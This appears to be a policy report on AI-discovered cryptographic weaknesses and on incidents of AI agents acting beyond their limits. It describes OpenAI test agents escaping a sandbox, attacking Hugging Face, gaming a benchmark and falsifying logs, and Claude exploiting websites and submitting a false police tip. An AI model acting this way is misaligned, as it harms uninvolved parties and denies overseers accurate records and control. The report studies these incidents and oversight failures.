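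| 5. Signs of secret use | Evidence that somebody is already exploiting a break | Do as for grade 4, distrust messages and updates that rely on the cipher, and use fallback channels |

The grades measure how far the cipher itself has failed, which may not match the harm that follows. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, was only a grade 1 fault, but it let attackers read passwords and keys from the memory of web servers. Grade 1 faults can require very fast patching, as the PHP emergency of October 2026 did, but the fix is known and the cipher remains unbroken.

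An attack on paper moves from grade 3 to grade 4 when a hostile government could afford to carry it out. A workable rule would be to declare grade 4 once independent cryptographers confirm that an attacker could recover a key of a size in current use within a year for less than, say, $1 billion. The figure is a judgement, but officials could agree on one in advance. A developer could also reasonably withhold a model that found a grade 4 attack, because other users might repeat the discovery. This would only delay the attack's spread, since another company's model might find it too.

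### Two attacks on old RSA keys

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys, which its AI agents had found while working with cryptographers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one reduces the resources needed to forge signatures and the other reduces those needed to factor keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

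The forgery still takes four billion queries, according to Antipov (2026) in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, a Russian news report. If those queries go to the device that holds the key, as is usual in such attacks, they would take nearly seven weeks at a thousand a second. The attack would be easy to notice if the device counted its requests.

Both findings belong in grade 2. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards, stopped allowing 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013. The right response is to look for those still used in old equipment.

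It is less obvious how much the findings should worry people who use 2,048-bit keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, where a strength of *n* bits means that the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations. The standard estimates are about 80 bits for a 1,024-bit RSA key and 112 bits for a 2,048-bit one. The gap is

2¹¹² ÷ 2⁸⁰ = 2³² = 4,294,967,296

or about four billion times the work. (The match with the number of queries in the forgery is a coincidence.) A machine that broke the shorter key in one second would need about 136 years for the longer one. Antipov reports that DeepMind's work cut computing costs by a factor of 3.5, which is worth less than two bits. It would take about 18 savings of that size, one on top of another, to bring a 2,048-bit key down to the present strength of a 1,024-bit one.

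But the gap depends on the method. The estimates assume that an attacker uses the number field sieve, the fastest known way to factor large numbers on ordinary computers. For a number N, its work grows roughly as

exp( c × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3) ), with c ≈ 1.92

This gives about 87 bits for the shorter key and 117 for the longer. These figures differ from the standard ones because the formula leaves out constant factors, but the gap between the two keys is similar, at 30 bits. If a new method had a c of 1.5, the longer key would fall to about 91 bits, making it some 50 million times easier to break. A method whose work grew only with the cube of the key's length would be far worse, because doubling the length would make the key just eight times harder to break.

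Rumours of a breakthrough of that last kind spread in late November 2026. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces them partly to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had heard from several sources that OpenAI or Anthropic might have found one. Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was "intensively reviewing" claims about 2,048-bit RSA, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*. A likely source of the rumours was a set of six AI-generated mathematics papers from Google. Charles Guillemet, technology chief at the cryptocurrency security company Ledger, pointed out that the papers proved the running time of the existing sieve without the unproven assumptions that earlier analyses had needed, which does not make the sieve any faster.

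Anyone assessing the next attack on short keys should therefore ask how its advantage changes as keys get longer. A fixed advantage matters only for keys that are already weak, but one that grows is a grade 3 finding about the keys people use now.

### Attacks on newer designs

AI has gone further against ciphers that are not yet in use. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used the model Claude Mythos Preview to find a weakness in HAWK, a signature scheme then competing to become a NIST standard for post-quantum cryptography, which aims to resist future quantum computers. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, reports that the attack cut the work of recovering a key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Its designers confirmed the finding and withdrew the scheme.

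The model worked for about 60 hours at an estimated cost of $100,000, and Willison (2026) notes that people intervened mainly to urge it not to give up. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) also describes a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling, and says that neither result affected systems in use. The Cryptography Engineering (2026) blog cautions that the two results differ greatly in quality. Neither result warranted an emergency response, but the attack on HAWK shows that a model can find in days a weakness that specialists had missed for years.

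Anthropic's next result came close to standards that people were already adopting. On 30 November it published a quantum attack on certain "module lattices", the mathematical structures underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for encryption and signatures. Two weeks earlier it had shown the work to several outside cryptographers, whose verdict appears in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

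This is a clear case of grade 3. The attack gains its advantage as each structured component of the lattice grows, but the NIST standards keep those components a fixed size and add more of them to increase security. Against these standards, the attack would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations on a quantum computer, far more than older attacks that are themselves infeasible. The Review Group nevertheless expects someone to improve it soon. Its members advise organisations to keep moving to the new standards, pick the highest security level they can support and combine schemes based on different mathematics. They also ask AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, because a strong model's failed attack is also evidence.

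### The discovery nobody has described

Two days later, the US government announced a different problem without saying what it was. In the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, the White House cyber office, the National Security Agency and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies judged that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". On the same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. According to Tsai's (2026) roundup, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

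Cryptographers had to guess at the rest. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026), who maintains a widely used cryptography library, examined the algorithms the NSA told operators to look for. They included the common 256-bit elliptic curves, P-256 and Curve25519, but the agency accepted RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as stopgaps. Valsorda concluded that somebody had probably found an attack on 256-bit curves that runs on ordinary computers. These curves should offer 128 bits of strength, because the best known general attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of 2²⁵⁶.

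Nadim Kobeissi, another cryptographer, fairly objected that Valsorda's main clue, the absence of P-256 from the NSA's approved list, is weak evidence because the agency had dropped it a decade earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) likewise note in *Feds* that the guidance does not describe any of the listed algorithms as broken. But a ten-year-old list cannot explain why Google announced on 3 December, in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), that from 15 March 2027 its browser would stop trusting certificate authorities, the bodies that vouch for websites, if they sign with P-256 keys.

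The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken, in the cryptographers' sense of the word. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm had been briefed and advised people to assume that RSA was affected as well. But Chrome's rule does not cover RSA, and *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that RSA is unaffected. By 5 December, the rumours had gone from vague to specific, as Cook (2026) observed in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, and the public evidence pointed fairly consistently to 256-bit curves.

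The severity of the weakness is still unknown. The blogger int08h (2026) asks in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* what an attacker would need besides the public key. An attack that needs many signatures from one device would be serious but narrow. If an attack needs an enormous table, computed once, only rich governments might be able to use it at first. If the public key alone is enough, and the method works on other curves too, much of the internet is exposed.

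On the scale above, the discovery falls between grades 3 and 4. Officials have sped up their routine response. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, called the matter a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency, and Valsorda suggests that "immediate and widespread" may mean the attack is barely practical and few organisations could afford it. That would justify the routine response, but outsiders can't check, since the people who know the details have had to promise secrecy, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Bitcoin, which relies on its own 256-bit curve, hit a two-year low as the warnings spread, though the fall is evidence of little beyond investors' fears.

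If the attack works from a public key alone and somebody can afford to run it, its discoverers could prove this without revealing the method. They would generate a P-256 public key by a published recipe, for instance from the text of that morning's newspaper, so that nobody could know the matching private key in advance. Then they would publish the private key, which would settle the question for every government and company at once. Hostile governments would also learn that searching for the method is worth the money, which may be reason enough to hold the demonstration in private.

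### A backdoor that became less likely

An older suspicion about P-256 had only just been lifted. NIST published it in 2000 in a family of curves, each generated from a "seed", a long number that the NSA supplied without explaining its origin. Cryptographers feared that the agency had tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only the NSA knew about. They had reason to distrust the NSA because it did put a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG, a standard for generating random numbers, as Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*.

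In October 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had taken less than half an hour to trace the seeds to an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock. People had been looking for a joke phrase that an NSA employee was said to have used. Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. A planted backdoor is now much less plausible. Someone could still have tried several starting times, but that gives far less freedom to choose a convenient seed than an unexplained number would.

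The result removed one reason to distrust the curves but not the others, because an honestly chosen curve can still have a weakness that nobody knew about. If the rumours about Curve25519 are also right, a planted seed could not be the explanation anyway, since that curve did not come from the NSA.

### Breaks that stay hidden, and breaks that arrive overnight

A spy agency that breaks a cipher will keep the break secret, because it can keep reading its targets' messages only while they trust the cipher. A responsible company may also stay silent to give others time to replace the cipher. Soghoian points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War, and that the US process for deciding whether to disclose security flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics itself. Wang suspects that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit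 curves since 2015, when it dropped P-256. The timing is consistent with this, but also with the NSA simply wanting a wider safety margin.

The spying program Flame shows how long secret use can last. Security researchers discovered it in May 2012, mostly on computers in the Middle East. It spread within a network by posing as a Windows update, with a certificate that appeared to come from Microsoft. Its makers had exploited MD5, an outdated method for condensing a file into the short fingerprint that a signer signs. Cryptographers had shown in 2004 that two different files could share an MD5 fingerprint, and most of the industry was abandoning MD5, but one Microsoft licensing service still used it. The Dutch cryptographer Marc Stevens examined the certificate and found an unpublished variant of the attack.

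Flame had been running for at least two years before people found it, and they noticed the forgery only afterwards. The algorithm it broke was already obsolete, so a government that looked only for breaks of current standards would have missed a grade 5 case.

In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a post-quantum encryption scheme, under consideration for a later standard. Within weeks, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. The decisive step used a theorem from 1997. Earlier attacks had not steadily weakened SIKE, so tracking its estimated strength over time would have given no warning. The damage was slight only because hardly anyone depended on the scheme.

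An AI company could discover something similar by accident. According to a report in *The Information* that int08h quotes, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in November 2026 to stop using its models on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". The ban lowers the chance of an accidental discovery and a leak. But it also stops one of the best-equipped teams from looking for weaknesses that a less scrupulous team might find, so it will help only if someone trustworthy keeps looking for them.

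### Public alarms

Some evidence of a break would be visible to anyone, and factoring challenges are the oldest example. In the 1990s the company RSA began publishing large numbers, up to 2,048 bits long, for people to factor. In September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit number with existing software that Claude had adapted for graphics chips. Ivezic counts this as the second record in 16 days (*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026).

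*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one chip working for a year). By the formula for the number field sieve, a 1,024-bit number would take roughly 900 GPU-years and a 2,048-bit one about a trillion. Another record slightly above 896 bits would therefore mean little. A jump straight to the 1,536-bit number on the list would almost certainly mean that someone had found a new method, though a person keeping such a method secret would not enter the contest.

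Certificate logs can help detect attackers who use broken encryption to forge website certificates. Certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, and Chrome expects a certificate to come with a signed receipt from a log. A certificate that its supposed issuer never made would suggest forgery. But most logs sign their receipts with P-256 keys, so someone who could break P-256 might forge the receipt too and keep the certificate out of the logs. The forgery would then be discovered only if someone compared the receipt with the log.

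A forged signature on a software update would be easier to recognise, because the maker could deny having signed it. Investigators would first suspect that someone had stolen the key, which happens from time to time. Theft would no longer explain the forgeries if several unrelated companies found them in the same week, all used the same cipher, and kept their keys in separate, well-protected hardware.

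Long-dormant cryptocurrency could reveal a break in encryption because it offers a large reward to anyone who can steal it. Many of the earliest bitcoins sit in accounts whose public keys are visible to everyone, and anyone who worked out a private key could take the money. One old account becoming active might mean that its owner had found a lost password, but hundreds of unrelated accounts emptied within days would be strong evidence of a break. Bitcoin's curve differs from P-256, however, so an attack on one might not work on the other.

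These alarms would detect theft sooner than spying, because someone who only recorded encrypted traffic and read it later would forge nothing and move no coins. The best warning of spying may come from tests run in advance, as with self-replication. Anthropic and three universities have built one such test, CryptanalysisBench, to measure how well models attack ciphers. A sharp rise in scores on weakened versions of a standard would be a reason to examine the full standard more closely.

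### Could the replacement go faster?

Governments planned the move to post-quantum cryptography to guard against quantum computers. An executive order of June 2026 told US agencies to convert their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole transition by 2035, Matishak and Martin report. The quantum threat has been getting closer. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* recounts that the estimated number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, needed to break 2,048-bit RSA fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million in 2019. Physics World puts the latest estimate at 10,000. Someone still has to build such a machine, which gives some warning, but a new code-breaking method for ordinary computers would work on machines that attackers already own.

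The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule shows what this does to a timetable. Data are at risk if

x + y > z

where *x* is how long they must stay secret, *y* is how long the migration takes and *z* is the time until an attacker can break the old cipher. With medical records that must stay private for ten years and a migration that takes four, the old cipher has to hold for fourteen. If an attacker can already break it, *z* is zero, and even an instant migration would not protect the traffic that the attacker recorded last year. Speed protects only what people have yet to send.

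NIST responded on 3 December by telling organisations to accelerate aggressively and promising a revised, shorter schedule for retiring the old standards. Parts of the transition can happen very quickly. Google gave certificate authorities 102 days' notice. About one in four unexpired web certificates comes from an authority with a P-256 key (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*), but nearly all will expire before the deadline, and most sites will get a replacement at an ordinary renewal. Post-quantum key exchange is already widely available, so large websites and messaging services could probably switch in months.

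Signatures will take longer. By Chrome's deadline, certificate authorities will move to P-384 or RSA, which a quantum computer could still break, because post-quantum certificates for the web will not be ready until early 2027. Valsorda also notes that signatures are safe only once a system no longer accepts any vulnerable key, since a forger needs just one. A bank that installs new keys on all its servers is therefore still exposed if its cash machines accept an old one.

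Soghoian warns that the likely rush could take down important systems, and compares it to the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing. For the current discovery, a sensible compromise would be to change key exchange now, move signatures to the stopgaps over the next few months and test the post-quantum replacements properly. A demonstrated break of P-256 would justify accepting some outages to go faster. Going faster would do little for equipment that checks updates against a key fixed in its hardware, such as some cars and industrial controllers, because engineers would have to replace the parts or disconnect the machines.

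## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the public site for open-weight models. The public knows much more about this incident than about the encryption discovery in December. Both companies have published dated accounts, so outsiders can work out how long each took to notice the intrusion.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest used the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents left the sandbox, and some falsified parts of the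 records of their actions.

The best evidence on the intrusion's scale is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, conducted it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. Roughly 1,200 communicated with each other through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

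The agents were trying to pass the test. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. But in their written reasoning they assumed that an automated checker would examine how they got the answers, and METR found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about that checker. OpenAI was not running such a checker, so the agents could have scored full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

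The damage was limited. The agents copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the agents altered any public model or dataset.

### The detection delay

The times below come mainly from OpenAI's report.

| Date (UTC) | Event | Who knew |
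|---|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests after a short pause | OpenAI |
| 8 July, 00:06 | An agent reaches the public internet | Nobody |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials online and shares them | Nobody |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain confidential data from Hugging Face's own systems | Nobody |
| 13 July, 14:14 | The attack ends after Hugging Face cuts off access | Hugging Face, but not whose agents they were |
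| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert at OpenAI reports odd activity on its own systems | OpenAI, but not the link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and find the link | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |

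OpenAI's alert came 11 days and 12 hours after the first outside contact, and 8 days and 7 hours after the breach of Hugging Face. By then the attack had been over for nearly six days. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien that relies on earlier information, dates the escape to around 9 July and its discovery to 18 or 19 July. Agents gained broader internet access on 9 July, and the first delay is about ten days if counted from then.

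OpenAI took ten days to detect the intrusion, which is also Mandiant's median. But an ordinary victim is looking for an unknown intruder, while OpenAI had started these agents itself, owned the machines they ran on and had records of their reasoning.

Hugging Face was faster, with no more than 2 days and 10 hours between the breach and the last hostile action, even though the attack fell on a weekend. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security signals, spotted a pattern across several of them. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and reconstructed the attack in hours, which they say would normally have taken days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the attack's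 total at roughly 17,600 actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

Even Hugging Face's response came after most of the spread. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single part of its system to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Then, at about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but could not establish what it was. By the time Hugging Face shut the agents out, the attack had already lost most of its force. To prevent the worst of it, a warning would have had to reach, within about half a day, someone able to act on it.

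OpenAI's discovery also owed something to luck. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents in further tests, some of them running on another unreleased model, set off the alert by breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, but there is no sign in the record that OpenAI was about to find out without the second intrusion.

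OpenAI began halting the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

### Signs before the escape

People at OpenAI had seen parts of this behaviour for weeks. On 12 May, an agent in training could not find a file it needed and left a note asking other agents for it. More notes followed and grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. Around that time an internal team noticed both the board and the forbidden access, but OpenAI's report describes no response.

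On 26 June agents took administrator control of an internal service. The next day a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network scanning. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The activity continued for another week and grew so heavy that the service crashed on 4 July.

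That crash led to a proper investigation. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over the service. They shut it down, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the software flaw to the maker. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within about a day an agent had reached the internet again by a different route.

In June, detection took only about a day, and the failure came afterwards. OpenAI's report does not give the on-call staff's reasons, but they may have assumed that an alert they could trace to a test of hacking ability was just a normal result of the test. They needed to determine whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or the systems around it, and on 27 June they had enough information to do so.

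The July repair was competent, but it fixed the flaw without addressing the agents' behaviour. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May and responders had seen it in June, but this information had not reached the people who decided when to restart. Covino and colleagues also cite media reports that OpenAI had received warnings that its training methods could lead to an incident like this one.

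OpenAI had several warning signs, which intelligence analysts call indications, but no rule for when to act on them. It now concedes that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and it has begun to write such rules. Its monitors read the text in which models reason before acting, and staff are called in at any hour if there is a severe alert. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.

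The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is sensible when a pause causes so little disruption. The repair in early July held up tests for about two days. But the rule might not have worked on 27 June, when the responders understood the alert correctly and judged it tolerable. Staff could do the same under the new rule if they treat "it's only the test" as grounds for calling an alert a false positive. The list of behaviours would help more, because it would require them to escalate any attack on OpenAI's own service, whatever prompted it.

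OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents' reasoning was often explicit. But OpenAI revised the monitoring after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in the next one.

### What the outside inquiry could establish

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, two of them added after the team pointed out gaps in its data. The team received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, with their full reasoning, and the contents of the main message board. This is unusually good access for outsiders, and the figures for scale depend on it. OpenAI did not pay METR but gave it free use of OpenAI's models.

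The inquiry has four main limits:

- **Scope.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dates from 7 July or later. The training incidents in May and the second intrusion on 19 July lay outside it, and so did the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response.
- **Redactions.** OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public, and allowed only thirty direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR states that the cuts took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.
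- **Reliance on AI.** Nobody could read that much material in six days, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. The team caught it making several errors but not lying, and admits that it might not have noticed a lie.
- **Altered records.** About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries. Those the team found were small, obvious experiments, but subtler ones would have been harder to spot.

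METR also writes that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future and that this affected its drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

The main limitation is that METR did not check OpenAI's account of who noticed what and when, so the delays calculated above and the story of the missed signs depend largely on the company's word. Hugging Face's separate records support the dates of the attack. OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the account of May and June, because it damages the company, but the account could leave things out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises METR's proposal that AI companies log all such incidents and open the most serious to deeper investigation, preferably by independent researchers. With such a log, whoever approved the restart on 7 July would have had a record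 of the May and June episodes.

### Warning shot or elaborate cheating?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, published a personal view of the incident that was far more alarmed than the joint report. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) calls it "a major warning shot" and says it may be the last one people get. The cheating researchers knew of six months earlier typically involved a single agent editing a test or looking at an answer file. In this incident, more than a thousand agents worked together for days on projects that outlasted any one of them. Cotra writes that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

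She later explained that she expects leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company by about the end of February 2027. The operation could then tamper with the company's monitoring, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work, at a time when governments may depend on its systems.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, took almost the opposite view the day after OpenAI's announcement, saying that the agent had cheated but had not gone rogue. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, replied in the same article that "rogue" was fair if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended and did not imply malice.

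The detailed reports came out five weeks after Woodward spoke, and they contradict half of what he said. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt. But METR found that each agent was instructed to use one particular flaw in one particular target, and warned that any other method would fail. The agents often acknowledged this in their reasoning. One noted that it had permission to attack only the target server. Another wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

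The other half of Woodward's view holds up better. METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, and 97 cited information about the checker as one of their reasons. The agents were mainly trying to hide from that imagined checker and very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Nothing suggests that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. But some agents knowingly gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. This fits his account badly, because it is hard to describe as single-minded pursuit of an assigned task. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in other settings, and that habit may have carried over.

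Cotra has good reason to call the incident a warning shot, because it revealed a serious danger without causing a catastrophe. Covino and colleagues independently use the same term, and describe the incident as the first publicly verified case of AI models carrying out an entire intrusion into an uninvolved party's systems on their own. It does not amount to loss of control, because Hugging Face and OpenAI regained control within days at modest cost. On Apollo Research's scale it was a deviation, though it involved an unusually large number of agents.

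The forecast that it may be the last clear warning is harder to assess. It has some support, because OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice agents that made little effort to hide from people and left tens of thousands of messages behind. Agents that tried to hide could presumably have gone on for longer. But an agent that attacks another company also faces that company's defences, and Hugging Face's worked without help from OpenAI. The operation Cotra fears would stay inside the developer, where no outside victim could raise the alarm.

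"More than halfway" to a takeover is a feeling, not a measurement. Every step after the hidden operation requires people to fail again, and the July incident tested few of those steps. The prediction about agents' abilities is more useful because researchers could test it under controlled conditions by the end of February.

Some of the disagreement is about what to fix. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who has tested AI models at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that OpenAI should probably have physically separated the test from the rest of the world. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra thinks stronger containment alone is "a losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will find new gaps. She wants rules that apply to every company.

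OpenAI's early experiments suggest that motives can be easier to change than she implies. Its models' tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems in ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its public products. But a hundredfold reduction from 700 agents would still leave seven, and a single agent found the Hugging Face credentials that the others went on to use.

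### Whether intent should matter to a trigger

The first response should not depend on the agents' motives. On 13 July, Hugging Face's staff did not know whose agents they were facing or what the agents were after. They guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight one. Both guesses were wrong, but this did not affect the work of closing the hole and replacing the stolen credentials. METR's team needed six days and about $400,000 worth of computing to reach a tentative account of motives. An emergency trigger that depended on such an account would always be late, and one that required malice would never have fired in this case, even after the agents had taken over part of another company's network.

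Observable facts are a better basis for halting a test. A developer could commit to halting whenever an agent acts on a system it doesn't have permission to use, whatever the reason. This rule would have applied by 26 May, when agents first reached the internet against the rules, and again on 26 June and 8 July.

Gruetzemacher would make the length of a halt depend on motive, lifting it quickly after an accident but waiting for proof that the threat was gone if the system was hostile. OpenAI treated the June takeover of its internal service as an accident. After discovering it on 5 July, the company repaired the flaw and restarted within two days, and the agents found another way out. They were not hostile to OpenAI, but they kept looking for a gap, which had the same effect as hostility for the people guarding the sandbox. It would be safer to require proof that the threat is gone before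 restarting any system that has got past one barrier and gone on to probe the next.

The agents' inclinations also matter in deciding which models to withdraw. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all use and training of the research model and models derived from it, but it kept GPT-5.6 Sol on the market. OpenAI argues that the public version runs with safeguards that it had switched off for the test, and that these would have caught most of the dangerous actions. That argument is reasonable for ordinary customers but less reassuring about OpenAI's own research, where the safeguards were missing.

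### The official reaction

OpenAI (2026) described the events on 21 July as "an unprecedented cyber incident". The US government's response was mild. A White House official told Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Fox Business, *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement. The published accounts record no declaration of emergency and no government order to halt a model. Covino and colleagues think the incident was probably not serious enough for state laws to require a report, and the companies chose to disclose what the public has learned.

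By the time the White House could react, emergency powers would have been of little use, because the attack had ended eight days earlier and OpenAI had already blocked ExploitGym from running. An order to stop the tests between 8 and 13 July would have been effective and caused little disruption, but nobody with the power to give it knew that anything was wrong.

After 21 July, the one task left for an outside authority was to check that the research model had stopped running. OpenAI's staff reported by 23 July that they had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July they found another version still in use and shut that down too. It had seen little traffic, and OpenAI reports no harm from it. But for those six days, the only assurance that the models were off was a mistaken report from the company that had lost track of them.

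## Claude's unintended actions on real websites: when small incidents add up

The intrusion into Hugging Face, a single large incident, prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own models, where it found smaller ones. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites.

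Claude took four kinds of unintended action. It exploited basic software flaws to run commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, reached data that the owner had put behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but withheld the organisations' names. It judged the real-world effects to be minimal.

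None of the examples began as a hacking exercise. 박정환's (2026) Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, describes a scientific task that required a public tool hosted by a university. When the tool returned an error, Claude extracted code from the university's server and used a flaw in it to run the calculation there. In another case, Claude found an access token in the settings file of a local government's map site and used it to query the server directly. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given.

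Anthropic found most of the cases by reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model did and how it reasoned. It began in July with tests that should have had no internet access, then moved on to tests that were deliberately given access. Because Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, even rare behaviour tends to appear. The search was unfinished when the report came out, so there is no final total, and nobody can calculate a rate from the examples.

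### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude filled in the tip form and indicated it might have information about one of the murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), the police later found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

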